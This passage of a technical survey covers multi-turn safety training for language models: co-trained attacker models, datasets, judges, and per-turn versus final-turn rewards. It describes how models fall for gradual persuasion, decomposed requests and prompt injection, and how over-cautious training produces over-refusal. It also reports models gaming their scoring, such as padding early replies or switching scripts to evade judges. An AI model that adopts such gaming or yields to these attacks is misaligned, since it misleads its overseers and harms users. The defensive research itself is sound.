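A general-purpose model that is only prompted to attack may not be very good at it. *MTSA* (2025) instead trains a red-team model over several rounds and has GPT-4o score each of the defender's replies. This requires the developer to train an attacker as well, but the attacker can then generate fresh conversations against the current defender. Rewarding only success does not encourage the attacker to vary its approach once it finds one that works, so the developer must encourage variety separately.

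Other teams have applied similar methods to models that accept images. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) uses several models and an image generator to produce 11,270 conversations, then filters them by having models judge one another's output. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) provides 12,934 conversations for fine-tuning and 2,000 for reinforcement learning, each one to ten turns long. It uses a tutor model that adapts its attacks to the model being trained.

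### STREAM: people label every turn

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, had people label conversations rather than write them. For their method, STREAM, they gathered 2,177 conversations from existing automated attacks on GPT-4-series models. Annotators decided whether each turn showed an intent to attack. If it did, they assigned it to one or more of 37 categories of harm, each with a severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning for every turn, guided by the human labels. The reasoning therefore justifies labels that people had already chosen, and may not resemble how they chose them.

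Unlike a model in a live conversation, the annotators also knew the attacker's goal from the start. A request for a warmer reference letter looks suspicious to someone who knows the user will later ask for a forged award. A system trained on these labels could learn to treat ordinary early turns as attacks.

Kuo and colleagues used the data to train a small moderator, a separate model that reads the conversation and adds a warning to the user's message when it detects a risk. The chatbot's parameters don't change. With the moderator attached, GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 91.3 to 87.2 percent. The drop is consistent with the moderator adding warnings to some harmless questions.

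| Source | Who plays the user | Conversations | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Professional red-teamers | 537 | Testing defences |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Two fixed scripts | 1,500 | Testing models |
| Ren and colleagues | One attacker model | 1,680 (1,000 in the appendix) | Fine-tuning |
| Rahman and colleagues | A planner and an attacker, guided by a verifier | 30,695 | Fine-tuning |
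| Kuo and colleagues | Existing automated attacks | 2,177 | Training a moderator |

### Turning the reference letter into training data

Suppose the seed is to get a false award into a reference letter, and an attacker playing the manager succeeds in four turns. The first two replies are honest drafts, the third rounds the length of employment up to three years, and the fourth adds the award. A verifier might score the four replies 1, 1, 3 and 5.

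Before using this conversation, the developer should check that the manager mentions somewhere in it that the company never gave the award. If that fact appears only in the seed, the model can't tell this award from a real one, and the example would teach it to distrust awards in general.

The developer then decides which reply to rewrite. Rahman and colleagues would replace the last one. Ren and colleagues use a judge to find the first harmful reply, which in this case might be the one that rounds up the dates, and insert the refusal there.

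In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewrite harmful final replies and some earlier ones. Their attacker explores many branches of a conversation, and they record how often each move leads to a successful attack. If ten branches pass through a request for stronger praise and seven of them end with an invented award, the risk ratio for that request is 0.7. When the ratio exceeds a threshold, they rewrite the reply at that point, even if it contains nothing harmful.

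This catches trouble early, but the ratio is based only on attackers. Presumably very few real managers who ask for a warmer letter go on to invent an award. A cautious reply at that point would inconvenience many honest users to stop a few dishonest ones, who would still have two more requests to make.

If the developer chooses the award, a good replacement might read: "I've left out the award because you said the company didn't give her one. I've also corrected the dates to two years and seven months. Is there a project she did well that I could describe instead?" This reply declines to include the false claim, corrects the earlier concession, and still gives the manager a usable letter.

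For supervised fine-tuning, the example is now complete. For DPO, the developer also keeps the original reply. In the DPO loss, $x$ is everything up to and including the award request, $y_w$ is the new reply, and $y_l$ is the letter with the invented award. Apart from the invented award, the two replies should be as similar as possible. If every preferred reply is a short note and every rejected one is a full letter, the model can reduce its loss just by learning to write less. Reinforcement learning needs only $x$ and a way to score whatever the model writes next.

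The last part is a matched harmless conversation. The manager has the same tone and makes the same four requests, but the company did give the award and the employee did stay three years. The preferred reply adds the award, and the rejected reply is a refusal. Length, flattery and the number of revisions are the same in both conversations, so the model has to attend to the facts.

*ShallowDefend* uses a coarser version of this idea. Half of its training conversations are attacks, and the other half are ordinary chats from a public collection called UltraChat, matched to the attacks in form and depth. If the ordinary chats looked nothing like the attacks, a model could learn to refuse any long, winding conversation.

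### Should the history contain past concessions?

Conversations from successful attacks usually contain concessions, such as the wrong dates in the letter. Keeping those mistakes in the history lets the model practise recovering from them, which it couldn't do if it trained only on histories of good behaviour. Qi and colleagues' remedy for shallow alignment gives similar practice within a single reply.

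The model may also learn the slip. Fine-tuning can make every reply in an example more probable, or only the last. If training covers every reply, an example meant to teach the model to leave out the award also teaches it to round up the dates. The developer can avoid this by calculating the loss only on the rewritten reply and treating the rest of the conversation as context.

It also matters which model made the concessions. In XGuard-Train, they came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, but Rahman and colleagues used the data to train much smaller Llama and Qwen models. A small model may give way sooner or in different words, so it spends some of its training learning to recover from mistakes it would never have made. Developers can solve this by having the model being trained write its own earlier turns, but they must then keep generating new conversations as the model changes.

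The data also contains little about what happens after a refusal. In XGuard-Train the refusal ends the conversation, whereas a manager who is refused the award may well ask again. Ren and colleagues' attack can adapt to a refusal by replacing the refused message with a reworded one, so the finished conversation doesn't show the refusal. Training on such data gives a model practice at refusing once. A fuller set would continue for several turns after the refusal. In some conversations the manager would merely insist, and in others the manager would produce the award certificate, which should change the model's answer.

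Neither Ren and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues compared conversation histories with and without concessions. A mixture seems safest because a deployed model will encounter both, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

### Refusal, redirection or partial help

Trainers disagree about the ideal reply. In *EOPSA* (2026), the model writing the target replies receives a hint indicating whether the request is harmful. It must explicitly refuse harmful requests without partially complying, though it may add constructive guidance that is strictly safe. For harmless requests, the hint forbids both refusals and safety disclaimers.

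*SHARD* (2026) aims to keep more of the answer. Its rules for dangerous but possibly legitimate activities preserve lawful and preventive information and remove details that would help someone cause harm. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) makes smaller edits, with one component identifying the harmful fragments of a reply and another rephrasing them.

For the reference letter, partial help is clearly best. Almost everything the manager wants is legitimate, and a flat refusal would withhold an honest letter because of one dishonest line. Partial help is riskier when the request concerns serious harm, especially in long conversations. One strategy in *MUSE* splits a harmful request into questions that each seem innocent. A model that always gives the safe part of an answer might give away the full harmful answer over several replies, none of which looks bad by itself. The target reply should therefore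 depend on what the user could assemble from the entire conversation.

The wording of refusals also affects what the model learns. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* includes refusals written by GPT-4o that begin with "I'm sorry". A fixed opening makes refusal easy to learn, but it encourages the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described. The replacements in XGuard-Train have to give a reason and suit the conversation, so they should give the model more to learn from.

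Labelling that takes little effort pushes developers toward coarser training targets. One version of *ShallowDefend* rewards the model whenever the decision it states before replying, either to refuse or to comply, matches the known type of conversation. This version excludes redirecting because both refusing and redirecting can be good responses to a harmful conversation, so a rule based only on the stated decision would have no single right answer. The researchers included redirection only in the version with a judge, which evaluates the reply itself.

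### How labels go wrong

Under that rule, the labels also come from the seeds. A conversation grown from a harmful seed is labeled harmful and an ordinary chat is labeled harmless, so nobody has to read the conversations to label them. These labels are wrong when an attack drifts away from its goal, which Ren and colleagues noticed happening gradually with an older automated method, Chain of Attack. A conversation that began as an attempt to forge an award and ended up being about fonts would still be labeled "refuse".

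Judges that read the same conversation can reach different verdicts. Ren and colleagues compared three automated judges with the majority vote of ten people. The people judged 80 percent of the attacks on Llama-3-8B successful. GPT-4o judged 74 percent successful, Llama Guard 2 58 percent and OpenAI's moderation service 100 percent.

If a judge misses a harmful reply, the conversation may drop out of the data. When the judge is meant to find the first harmful reply and misses it, the refusal goes in too late, and the missed reply stays in the history as though it were acceptable. If the judge flags a harmless reply, a refusal replaces it, and the model learns to refuse a harmless request.

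Automated attacks produce more false successes because they keep trying until the judge gives a reply the top score. Suppose a judge wrongly gives the top score to one harmless reply in a hundred, and an attacker gets 20 scored replies for each seed. If the errors are independent, about 18 percent of seeds will produce a false success even against a model that never gives a harmful reply. XGuard-Train allowed up to five plans per seed with several turns in each, so 20 is realistic.

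Rahman and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting only a score of 5. They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two other classifiers and found 84.5 percent agreement with one from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests, and 69 percent with Llama Guard 3. Those figures come from test attacks, so they don't show how many refusals in XGuard-Train respond to harmless requests. Having people review a random sample would give a direct estimate and would cost far less than having them write the conversations.

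### Why the data contains so little warmth

Nearly all of these conversations start from a list of harmful requests, because such lists already exist. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes several public safety resources, including BeaverTails, with 333,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled in 14 categories of harm, and HarmBench, with 510 harmful behaviours. A developer who starts from sources like these gets conversations about fraud, drugs and hacking. No comparable collection exists for conversations in which a user befriends the model and it becomes less likely to give answers that would disappoint them.

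Harmful requests also have a clear end point: a verifier can detect, for example, when a reply contains instructions for a scam. It is much harder to say at which message a friendly conversation became manipulative, or whether a model that changed its mind in a moral argument was weak or had heard a good reason. Developers can't just replace the last reply in such an argument with a refusal, so researchers who train models on disputes about beliefs need other labels.

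Attackers have little incentive to be patient. X-Teaming's successful attacks took about four turns, and Li and colleagues' red-teamers had half an hour. Both could usually reach their goal without first building rapport over ten messages. Real conversations that build rapport this slowly certainly exist, but they are often private, and developers can't easily publish them.

Public data is therefore scarcest in an area where it may be badly needed. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted furthest from the assistant role in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Developers could use the same cooperating models to fill the gap, giving the planner goals such as making refusal seem unkind. They would especially need harmless counterparts for these conversations, because the model could otherwise learn to distrust kindness. For every manager who spends ten messages describing the employee's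 terrible year and then asks for a false award, the data should include another who is just as warm and only wants an honest letter.

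## Does it help if the attacker learns alongside the model?

A set of training conversations collected in advance contains the same attacks throughout training. Eventually the model refuses nearly all of them and learns little more from them, but a real user who is refused can try something else. Several teams have therefore trained the attacker too, so that it keeps searching for attacks that still work on the current model. The results are mostly favourable, but much of the evidence comes from attackers that write only one message.

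### How the loop works

The developer takes turns training the attacker and the defender. First the defender stays frozen while the attacker tries to get unsafe replies from it, and training makes the attacker's successful messages more likely. Then the attacker stays frozen while the defender answers its new attacks, and training makes safe replies more likely. The attacker then trains again, against the improved defender.

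A fixed attacker lets the defender take a shortcut. Suppose an attacker playing the manager always uses compliments to work up to the false award. The defender can get a perfect score by learning to distrust compliments, without learning anything about false claims. If the attacker is learning too, it stops getting reward for compliments once the defender distrusts them, and it has to find another approach, such as claiming that a colleague has confirmed the award.

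Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use about the simplest possible rewards. One model plays both sides. As attacker it writes a single message, and a judge gives the reply a harm score $s$ from 1 to 5. The two sides then receive

$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-s}{4}$$

A score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The rewards always add up to 1, so one side gains what the other loses. But on its own, this scheme gives the maximum reward to a defender that refuses everything.

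*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the defender from winning by refusing every request. Its method, Self-RedTeam, also has one model write single-message attacks and answer them, but half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmless request to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses it. With a harmful request, the attacker wins if the defender complies.

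They also work out where such a game would end if training went perfectly. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose harmful replies earn the defender a negative reward and a plain refusal earns zero. The defender could always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium, $v$, is at least zero. The attacker can't push that average below $v$ by switching to some other message $m$, because then it would not be an equilibrium. So for every possible message,

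$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot \mid m)}\big[r(m, y)\big] \;\geq\; v \;\geq\; 0$$

where $\pi_D^*$ is the defender at equilibrium and $y$ its reply. Nothing in the argument requires the attack to be a single message, so it should hold for conversations too. But it concerns averages, and a few harmful replies could hide among many good ones. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap by requiring the defender's reply to be the best available for each message separately. Every reply it might give then scores at least as well as a refusal. Both results rely on the judge's idea of harm, and neither team expects real training to reach the equilibrium exactly.

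### Three rounds with an attacker that converses

In *MTSA*, the attacker converses with the defender for up to five turns. On each turn, it reads the defender's last reply, reasons privately about what to try, and writes the next message. Its reward combines the harmfulness of the outcome with a bonus for varied attacks. The defender's reward combines safety and helpfulness, and depends on how the conversation ends. Each of the three rounds used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

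The final attacker succeeded against the original Zephyr-7B, a small open model, 74.5 percent of the time. Against the versions of Zephyr trained for one, two and three rounds, its success rate fell to 42.5, 30.5 and 23.5 percent. Against Llama-2-7B, it fell from 50.5 percent to 32.0, 27.5 and 24.0. The first round accounted for well over half of the drop in both models.

The researchers compared this with two earlier methods, MART and HARM, after three rounds of each. The attack success rates for Zephyr-7B, in percent, were as follows:

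| Training method | Final attacker from *MTSA* | BeaverTails | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 24.5 | 41.2 |
| HARM | 52.5 | 17.5 | 26.8 |
| MART | 48.5 | 15.5 | 26.8 |
| *MTSA* | 23.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The first column favours the new method, because its defender had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker and the others had not. The new method leads MART by 25 points in that column, 8 on the multi-turn CoSafe prompts and 4 on BeaverTails, which tests single messages. On Llama-2-7B, the final attacker succeeded 36.5 percent of the time after MART and 39.0 percent after HARM. The new method also preserved helpfulness better. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, stayed at about 6.8, while MART lowered it to 6.5 and HARM to 6.4.

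The published algorithm updates both models from the same conversations, so the finished defender had trained against the second attacker but not the third, which was used in the test. This made the test somewhat harder than reusing the second attacker would have. Training a fourth attacker against the finished defender would have made it harder still, but the researchers did not do this.

These results don't show how much the attacker's learning contributed. MART also updates its attacker, but that attacker uses single messages, and no version of the experiment kept the conversational attacker frozen for all three rounds.

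### Freezing the attacker for comparison

Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, though with single-message attacks. MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender. It first teaches the attacker 20 ways to reword a request, then alternates between the two models as described above. In training, the attacker rewrites each request once and the defender answers once, although Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a multi-turn framework.

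Both teams tested their defenders on reworded requests from WildJailbreak. The figures are percentages:

| Study and training | Harmful attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fixed set of attacks | 51.4 | 98.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, learning attacker | 27.2 | 95.5 |
| Wen and colleagues, frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 |
| Wen and colleagues, learning attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 |

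The two studies used different models and judges, so results can only be compared within each study. In Liu and colleagues' study, training against a learning attacker almost halved the attack success rate. The defender trained without one quickly reached near-perfect scores on its training attacks but did worse on new ones, which is consistent with overfitting. When Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples to preserve conversational quality, the gap narrowed to 50.5 percent without the learning attacker and 37.2 percent with it.

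Wen and colleagues got a lower success rate with the frozen attacker, but training against the learning attacker led to less over-refusal. Their fully co-trained defender answered 94.5 percent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, compared with 81.2 percent for the defender that faced a frozen attacker. The two teams' results may differ because Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Wen and colleagues froze a trained attacker that could still write new messages. Such an attacker may provide much of the variety that a developer wants from a learning one.

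Neither MAGIC nor Self-RedTeam transferred strongly to conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut the success rate of single-message attacks in WildGuardTest from 36.5 to 2.3 percent. Wen and colleagues also attacked this model with X-Teaming, which plans over several turns. The share of harmful goals reached by at least one of ten strategies fell only from 94.9 percent to 85.4 percent with MAGIC and 89.9 percent with Self-RedTeam. When every attempt was counted separately, MAGIC lowered the success rate from 50.7 to 43.0 percent. Liu and colleagues also ran X-Teaming and saw drops of 8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 10 for the 14B version and 26 for the 3B version. Given these results, developers can't assume that co-training on single messages will also protect a model against gradual persuasion.

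### GPT-Red and prompt injection

OpenAI has run by far the largest version of the loop. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, an attacker trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red mainly focuses on prompt injection. In the indirect form, a stranger hides instructions in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them instead of its user. In the direct form, the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

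*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) starts from an ordinary task, such as searching files to answer a question, and lets the attacker edit one thing the defender will read. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them as often as its budget allows. Training discards these trials and scores only the final attack. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward. Otherwise, the attacker's reward depends on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender's depends on whether it ignored the attack and finished the task.

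A smaller experiment on direct prompt injection compared three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test drafts on the defender, and one that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the fastest gains and the defender most robust to attacks held out from training. This supports co-training over using a frozen attacker, even one that can test its drafts, though direct prompt injection is a different kind of attack from gradual persuasion.

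OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The team trained on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. On the stronger attacks and on kinds of tasks absent from training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent. When GPT-Red made new attacks on the model in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4 percent succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted text imitating its own private reasoning 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so training against GPT-Red can't explain all of the improvement.

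Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2. So the attacker and the model learn from each other slowly, over product generations. An attacker trains against past models, and the next model trains on its attacks.

Some of GPT-Red's training involved steering a chat toward forbidden help over several turns. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that multi-turn attacks and requests for harmful content received less training, and the gains they report for GPT-5.6 are for prompt injection.

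### When the defender stops gaining

More rounds of training don't necessarily produce a better defender. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, November 2026) includes a table of results from testing every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. The defender is a guardrail, a separate model that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. Training leaves its parameters unchanged and revises a library of written guidance about what to block and what to tell the user. The attacker also revises written guidance, and it adapts across turns by reading each rejection before it tries again.

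The average success rate across all the attackers was 51.0 percent against the initial guardrail, 36.5 percent after the first update and 32.7 percent after the second. The last two updates did not lower it further, and it stayed between 32.7 and 37.5 percent.

Each new attacker succeeded slightly more often than its predecessor against the same guardrail. The success rate rose from 35.9 to 37.5 percent against the first updated guardrail, from 31.2 to 35.9 against the second, and from 37.5 to 39.1 against the third. The table covers only 65 pairs of harmful and harmless goals, all from the training set, so these increases amount to about one, three and one extra successes. The early drop is much larger and more likely to be real. The team deployed the second updated guardrail rather than the last.

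A separate test on new scenarios gives a cleaner comparison. Attacks succeeded 31.1 percent of the time against the guardrail trained with the learning attacker, compared with 35.8 percent against the one trained only with the initial attacker. The guardrail trained with the learning attacker also let users complete more of their legitimate tasks while under attack, 68.4 percent compared with 64.2 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, so gaps of under five points are suggestive at best.

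### Attackers that repeat themselves

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) considers how an attacker rewarded only for success could lose variety through selection alone. Suppose an attacker writes 16 messages to get the award into the letter, 12 claiming that a colleague approved it and 4 appealing to sympathy. If six of the approval claims and one of the appeals succeed, approval claims make up 75 percent of the messages but 86 percent of the successes. Training reinforces the successful messages, so the next batch will probably contain even fewer appeals.

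Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how attack diversity changed in three co-training runs with single-message attacks. Diversity was the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal, divided by the untrained attacker's figure. After 12 rounds it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. In two of them it had first risen, to as much as 1.66, so a check after a few updates would have missed the later decline. Meanwhile, the attackers gained on the defenders, and their typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4 percent in the first three attacker updates to 40 percent in the last three.

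The experiment reproduced a finding that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). They first taught an attacker to write single messages, then to converse with a frozen defender and adapt to each reply, and only then trained the two together. They tried two recent remedies for loss of variety under GRPO, but neither solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues found that their co-trained attacker stayed varied, which seems to contradict this. But they compared it with an attacker trained against a frozen defender, which used one tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while the co-trained attacker used no tactic in more than 30 percent. They also measured variety across many requests, whereas Tava looked at attacks on the same goal. An attacker could vary its wording from subject to subject and still use only one approach to each. An improving defender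 may slow the narrowing without preventing it.

Wallace and colleagues got better results with several defenders at once. In early runs with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness. None of these studies tried the obvious counterpart for gradual persuasion, a group of defenders in which some resist flattery well and others resist escalation.

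### Forgetting old attacks

A defender can also lose resistance it once had. Suppose it learns to withstand flattery, and the attacker switches to false claims of authority. If the defender becomes less resistant to flattery as it adapts to those claims, the attacker can switch back. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, even though each update looks like progress.

The cross-play results contain a hint of this. The third attacker did best against the first three guardrails, but the second did best against the fourth and the last did best against the fifth. If later attackers were simply stronger, the last should have won everywhere. Man and colleagues therefore keep every earlier version and choose opponents by solving

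$$\max_{x} \min_{y}\; x^{\top} M y$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacker $i$ against guardrail $j$, and $x$ and $y$ are the proportions in which to use the attackers and guardrails. If flattery works 60 percent of the time on one guardrail and 10 percent on another, and false authority does the reverse, the solution is an even mixture of the two attackers, which succeeds 35 percent of the time against either guardrail. Training only against the latest opponent left the final guardrail at 36.2 percent attack success on new scenarios, compared with 31.1 for the mixture.

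Wang and colleagues keep a pool of messages that got sufficiently bad replies, rather than a pool of old attackers, and return to each message in training until the defender handles it well. They sample messages more often if they have low rewards or have seldom been revisited. Cycling isn't inevitable, however. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

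### Attackers that exploit the scoring

An attacker can earn its reward without finding a real weakness. One of OpenAI's attackers asked a model to reply in Chinese when the model's instructions banned emojis and symbols. The automatic check counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so it marked a reasonable answer as a failure. If the defender trains on attacks like this, it learns to refuse harmless requests.

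For harmful-content attacks, Wallace and colleagues reject any message that already contains the forbidden material and asks only for a superficial change. The equivalent in the letter example would be to paste in a finished reference with the false award and ask for a translation. Wallace and colleagues also reject messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' multi-turn training, the attacker often answered the harmful question itself instead of getting the defender to do so, so they give zero for messages with formatting that suggests an answer, such as numbered lists.

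The defender may also exploit the scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues penalise it for switching to a non-Latin script when the request is in English, since a judge may miss harm in another language. Liu and colleagues checked for such effects by scoring their models with judges not used in training, and most of the safety gains remained.

### What the loop costs

For single messages, the extra training time is moderate. Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44 to 48 percent longer than training on fixed attacks, because the model had to write the attacks during training.

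Generating conversations takes more computation than generating single-message attacks. In *MTSA*, 600 goals with up to five turns each require up to 3,000 attacker messages and 3,000 replies per round, five times as many as single-message attacks would, and the models must write them in order. Scoring the replies requires sampling further continuations, and the paper lists the time this takes among its method's main limitations. Even so, the average harmfulness of the replies the trained attacker obtained peaked at 3.49 on the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth, so more rounds against it would do little to test the model late in a long conversation.

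## What can the training signal score: one turn, the last turn or the whole conversation?

Once an attacker has gotten the model to give in over a conversation, the trainer has to turn that failure into scores for particular replies. In the reference letter, the fourth reply contains the invented award and clearly deserves a low score. The third reply only rounded up the dates, but it may have made the fourth more likely. The trainer can score each reply separately, score only the last one, or score a reply by how the conversation turns out after it. Another option is to train on single exchanges and try to prove something about whole conversations. These choices have very different consequences for the third reply.

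### The conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a decision process, in which a learner observes a state, chooses an action and moves to a new state. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, set out the version for chat. The state is everything the model has in front of it when it replies:

$$s_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$$

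The action is the whole reply $y_t$. The user then writes $x_{t+1}$, and the next state $s_{t+1}$ consists of the old state, the reply and the new message. After the last turn, $T$, a judge gives the whole trajectory $\tau$ a single score $R(\tau)$, called the return. For the letter, the return might range from 0 for a dishonest or useless letter to 1 for an honest and useful one.

The model chooses its replies but not the manager's messages, so the same reply can lead to different endings. Its value is therefore an average:

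$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \mid s_t, y_t\big]$$

The average covers everything that might follow $y_t$, including the user's later messages and the later replies of the model $\pi$, so the value of a reply depends on more than its wording. Rounding up the dates does little harm if the manager then says thank you and leaves, but a lot if the manager then asks for an award and the model tends to give in. The value also changes during training, because the model's later replies change.

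A trainer can rewind a conversation, which is a big advantage over most decision problems, such as controlling a robot that can drop and break a glass. Giving the model the saved text up to the third request puts it back in exactly the same state, and it can then try a different reply.

### Which reply caused the failure?

The return is a single score that arrives after several replies, so the trainer has to work out which of them made the bad ending likely. This is called the credit-assignment problem. The crudest method gives every reply the final score. A conversation that ends with the false award therefore penalizes the two honest drafts as much as the award. Some of this error averages out because honest drafts also appear in conversations that end well, but this takes many conversations.

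*Not All Turns Matter* estimated how unevenly responsibility falls, although its purpose was to train a better attacker. The researchers deleted one earlier turn from a finished conversation, kept the attacker's last message and had the target model answer again. The credit for turn $t$ is the resulting drop in harmfulness:

$$c_t = h(y_T) - h(y_T')$$

Here $h$ is the judge's harm score, $y_T$ the original last reply and $y_T'$ the new one. In successful attacks, deleting an earlier turn made the last reply safe in 47.1 percent of cases. The other 52.9 percent of earlier turns were redundant, so giving every turn equal credit would have been wrong for around half of them. In failed attacks, 94.1 percent of deletions did not change the outcome. Some of the changes in outcome are probably due to chance, because a model may refuse a message once and comply with the same message another time.

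Deleting turns one at a time can also assign credit wrongly when turns interact. Suppose the model will add the award if it has either rounded the dates or inflated the praise. Deleting one concession leaves the other in place, so the model still adds the award and both concessions appear redundant. If the model adds the award only after making both concessions, deleting either one prevents the failure, and each gets full credit for it.

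A defender's trainer also needs a slightly different test, one that estimates how the conversation would have ended if the model had answered the same message differently. Deleting a turn doesn't test this, because it removes the manager's message along with the model's reply, and the manager will still send that message. The defence in *Not All Turns Matter* partly addresses this. It uses the credit scores to find "latent-risk turns", the early turns that prepared a failure, and rewrites the replies there in a different way from the reply that does the harm.

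### Scoring each reply on its own

Per-turn reward avoids the credit-assignment problem by giving every reply its own score:

$$r_t = J(s_t, y_t) \qquad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

The judge $J$ scores the quality of each reply, usually with some of the surrounding conversation as context. The trainer gets feedback on every turn without waiting for the conversation to end. If the model adds the award on the second turn and takes it back on the fourth, the second reply still scores 0.

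The weakness appears at the third turn of the letter. Suppose one candidate reply keeps "two years and seven months" and the other says "three years". People often round dates, so a lenient judge gives both replies a score of 1. Equal scores produce advantages of zero under GRPO and leave DPO with no better and worse reply to pair, so the model learns nothing from the one turn where a different reply might have changed the ending.

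A stricter judge would score these two replies differently, since rounding up is a small untruth. But many first steps contain nothing that any judge could penalize. For example, changing "reliable" to "outstanding" expresses an opinion that a manager is entitled to hold.

Showing the judge more of the conversation helps only partly. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, a large model uses the full dialogue to score the safety and helpfulness of each turn. It can detect a request that continues an earlier one, but it can only estimate how much a particular reply contributed to what came later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which trains models in simulated teaching dialogues, suggests that judges of single turns go wrong here because the effect of one decision on a whole conversation is hard to capture.

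Trainers who combine the per-turn scores into one number face a further difficulty. If the four replies score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, which looks like a fairly good conversation. With nine good replies and one terrible one, it is 0.9. *SaFeR-Steer* therefore mixes the average with the worst score:

$$R(\tau) = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the four-turn conversation gets 0.375 and the ten-turn one 0.45, while a conversation with no bad reply gets 1. A failure in the middle now lowers the return as much as one at the end. But the whole conversation again gets a single score, so the trainer again has to work out which reply caused it.

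*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* changes the weights of the turns instead. It generates eight versions of each conversation and gives more weight to turns where the safety scores are low on average or vary a lot between versions. This directs training toward turns where the judge's scores suggest the model is unreliable. In the letter example, all eight replies at the third turn would score 1, so that turn would get little weight.

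### Scoring only the last reply

Final-turn reward goes to the other extreme. *ShallowDefend* defines the return as

$$R(\tau) = r(y_T \mid x_{1:T},\, y_{1:T-1})$$

so the score depends on the last reply, read in the light of everything before it. The training update also affects the probability of the last reply only. Leaving out GRPO's safeguards against large steps, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat{A} \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_{T,k} \mid s_T,\, y_{T,<k}\big)\Big]$$

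where $\mathcal{J}$ is the expected return that training tries to raise, $y_{T,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the last reply and $\hat{A}$ its advantage. The sum contains no tokens from earlier replies. They matter only as context.

The argument for rewarding only the final turn is that multi-turn attacks usually do their damage at the end. The earlier requests are easy to answer safely, so a signal spread over all turns consists mostly of easy successes. According to *ShallowDefend*, such a signal would teach the model to defend only where defence is easy. Final-turn reward applies the whole signal to the award request. It also gives the model practice at recovering from earlier concessions, which some of the histories will contain.

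Scoring the last turn can still distort the model's earlier replies. When *ShallowDefend* limited only the total length of a conversation, the model learned to pad its replies to the easy early messages until it had no room left to answer the hard one, so the researchers had to cap the length of each reply.

It also matters who wrote the conversation history. When finished conversations come from a dataset, the model learns from another model's concessions rather than its own. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

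Who writes the history is a separate choice from which turn to score. In *ShallowDefend*, the defender writes all of its own replies during training, so its side of the history is realistic, but the user's messages come from a script. The manager may therefore say "since we've already agreed on three years" to a model that never agreed to that, which makes refusal easier than it would be if the manager had noticed the lack of agreement.

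Letting the model write its own history also makes the scores noisier. For each scripted attack, *ShallowDefend* generates 16 conversations and compares their last replies. By then, only some of the 16 histories may contain concessions. A mediocre refusal after the model has held firm can score as well as an excellent recovery after it has conceded. The comparison still works on average, but part of each reply's advantage reflects the earlier turns.

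In the letter example, the award request now produces a clear signal, but the third reply receives none. The formula doesn't guarantee that the third reply will change, but it may, because the same parameters produce every reply and a model that becomes more careful about awards may also become more careful about dates.

Final-turn reward also misses any failure before the last turn, just as a test of only the last reply does. In training data built from scripted attacks, the harmful request comes last by design, but in real conversations its position isn't fixed.

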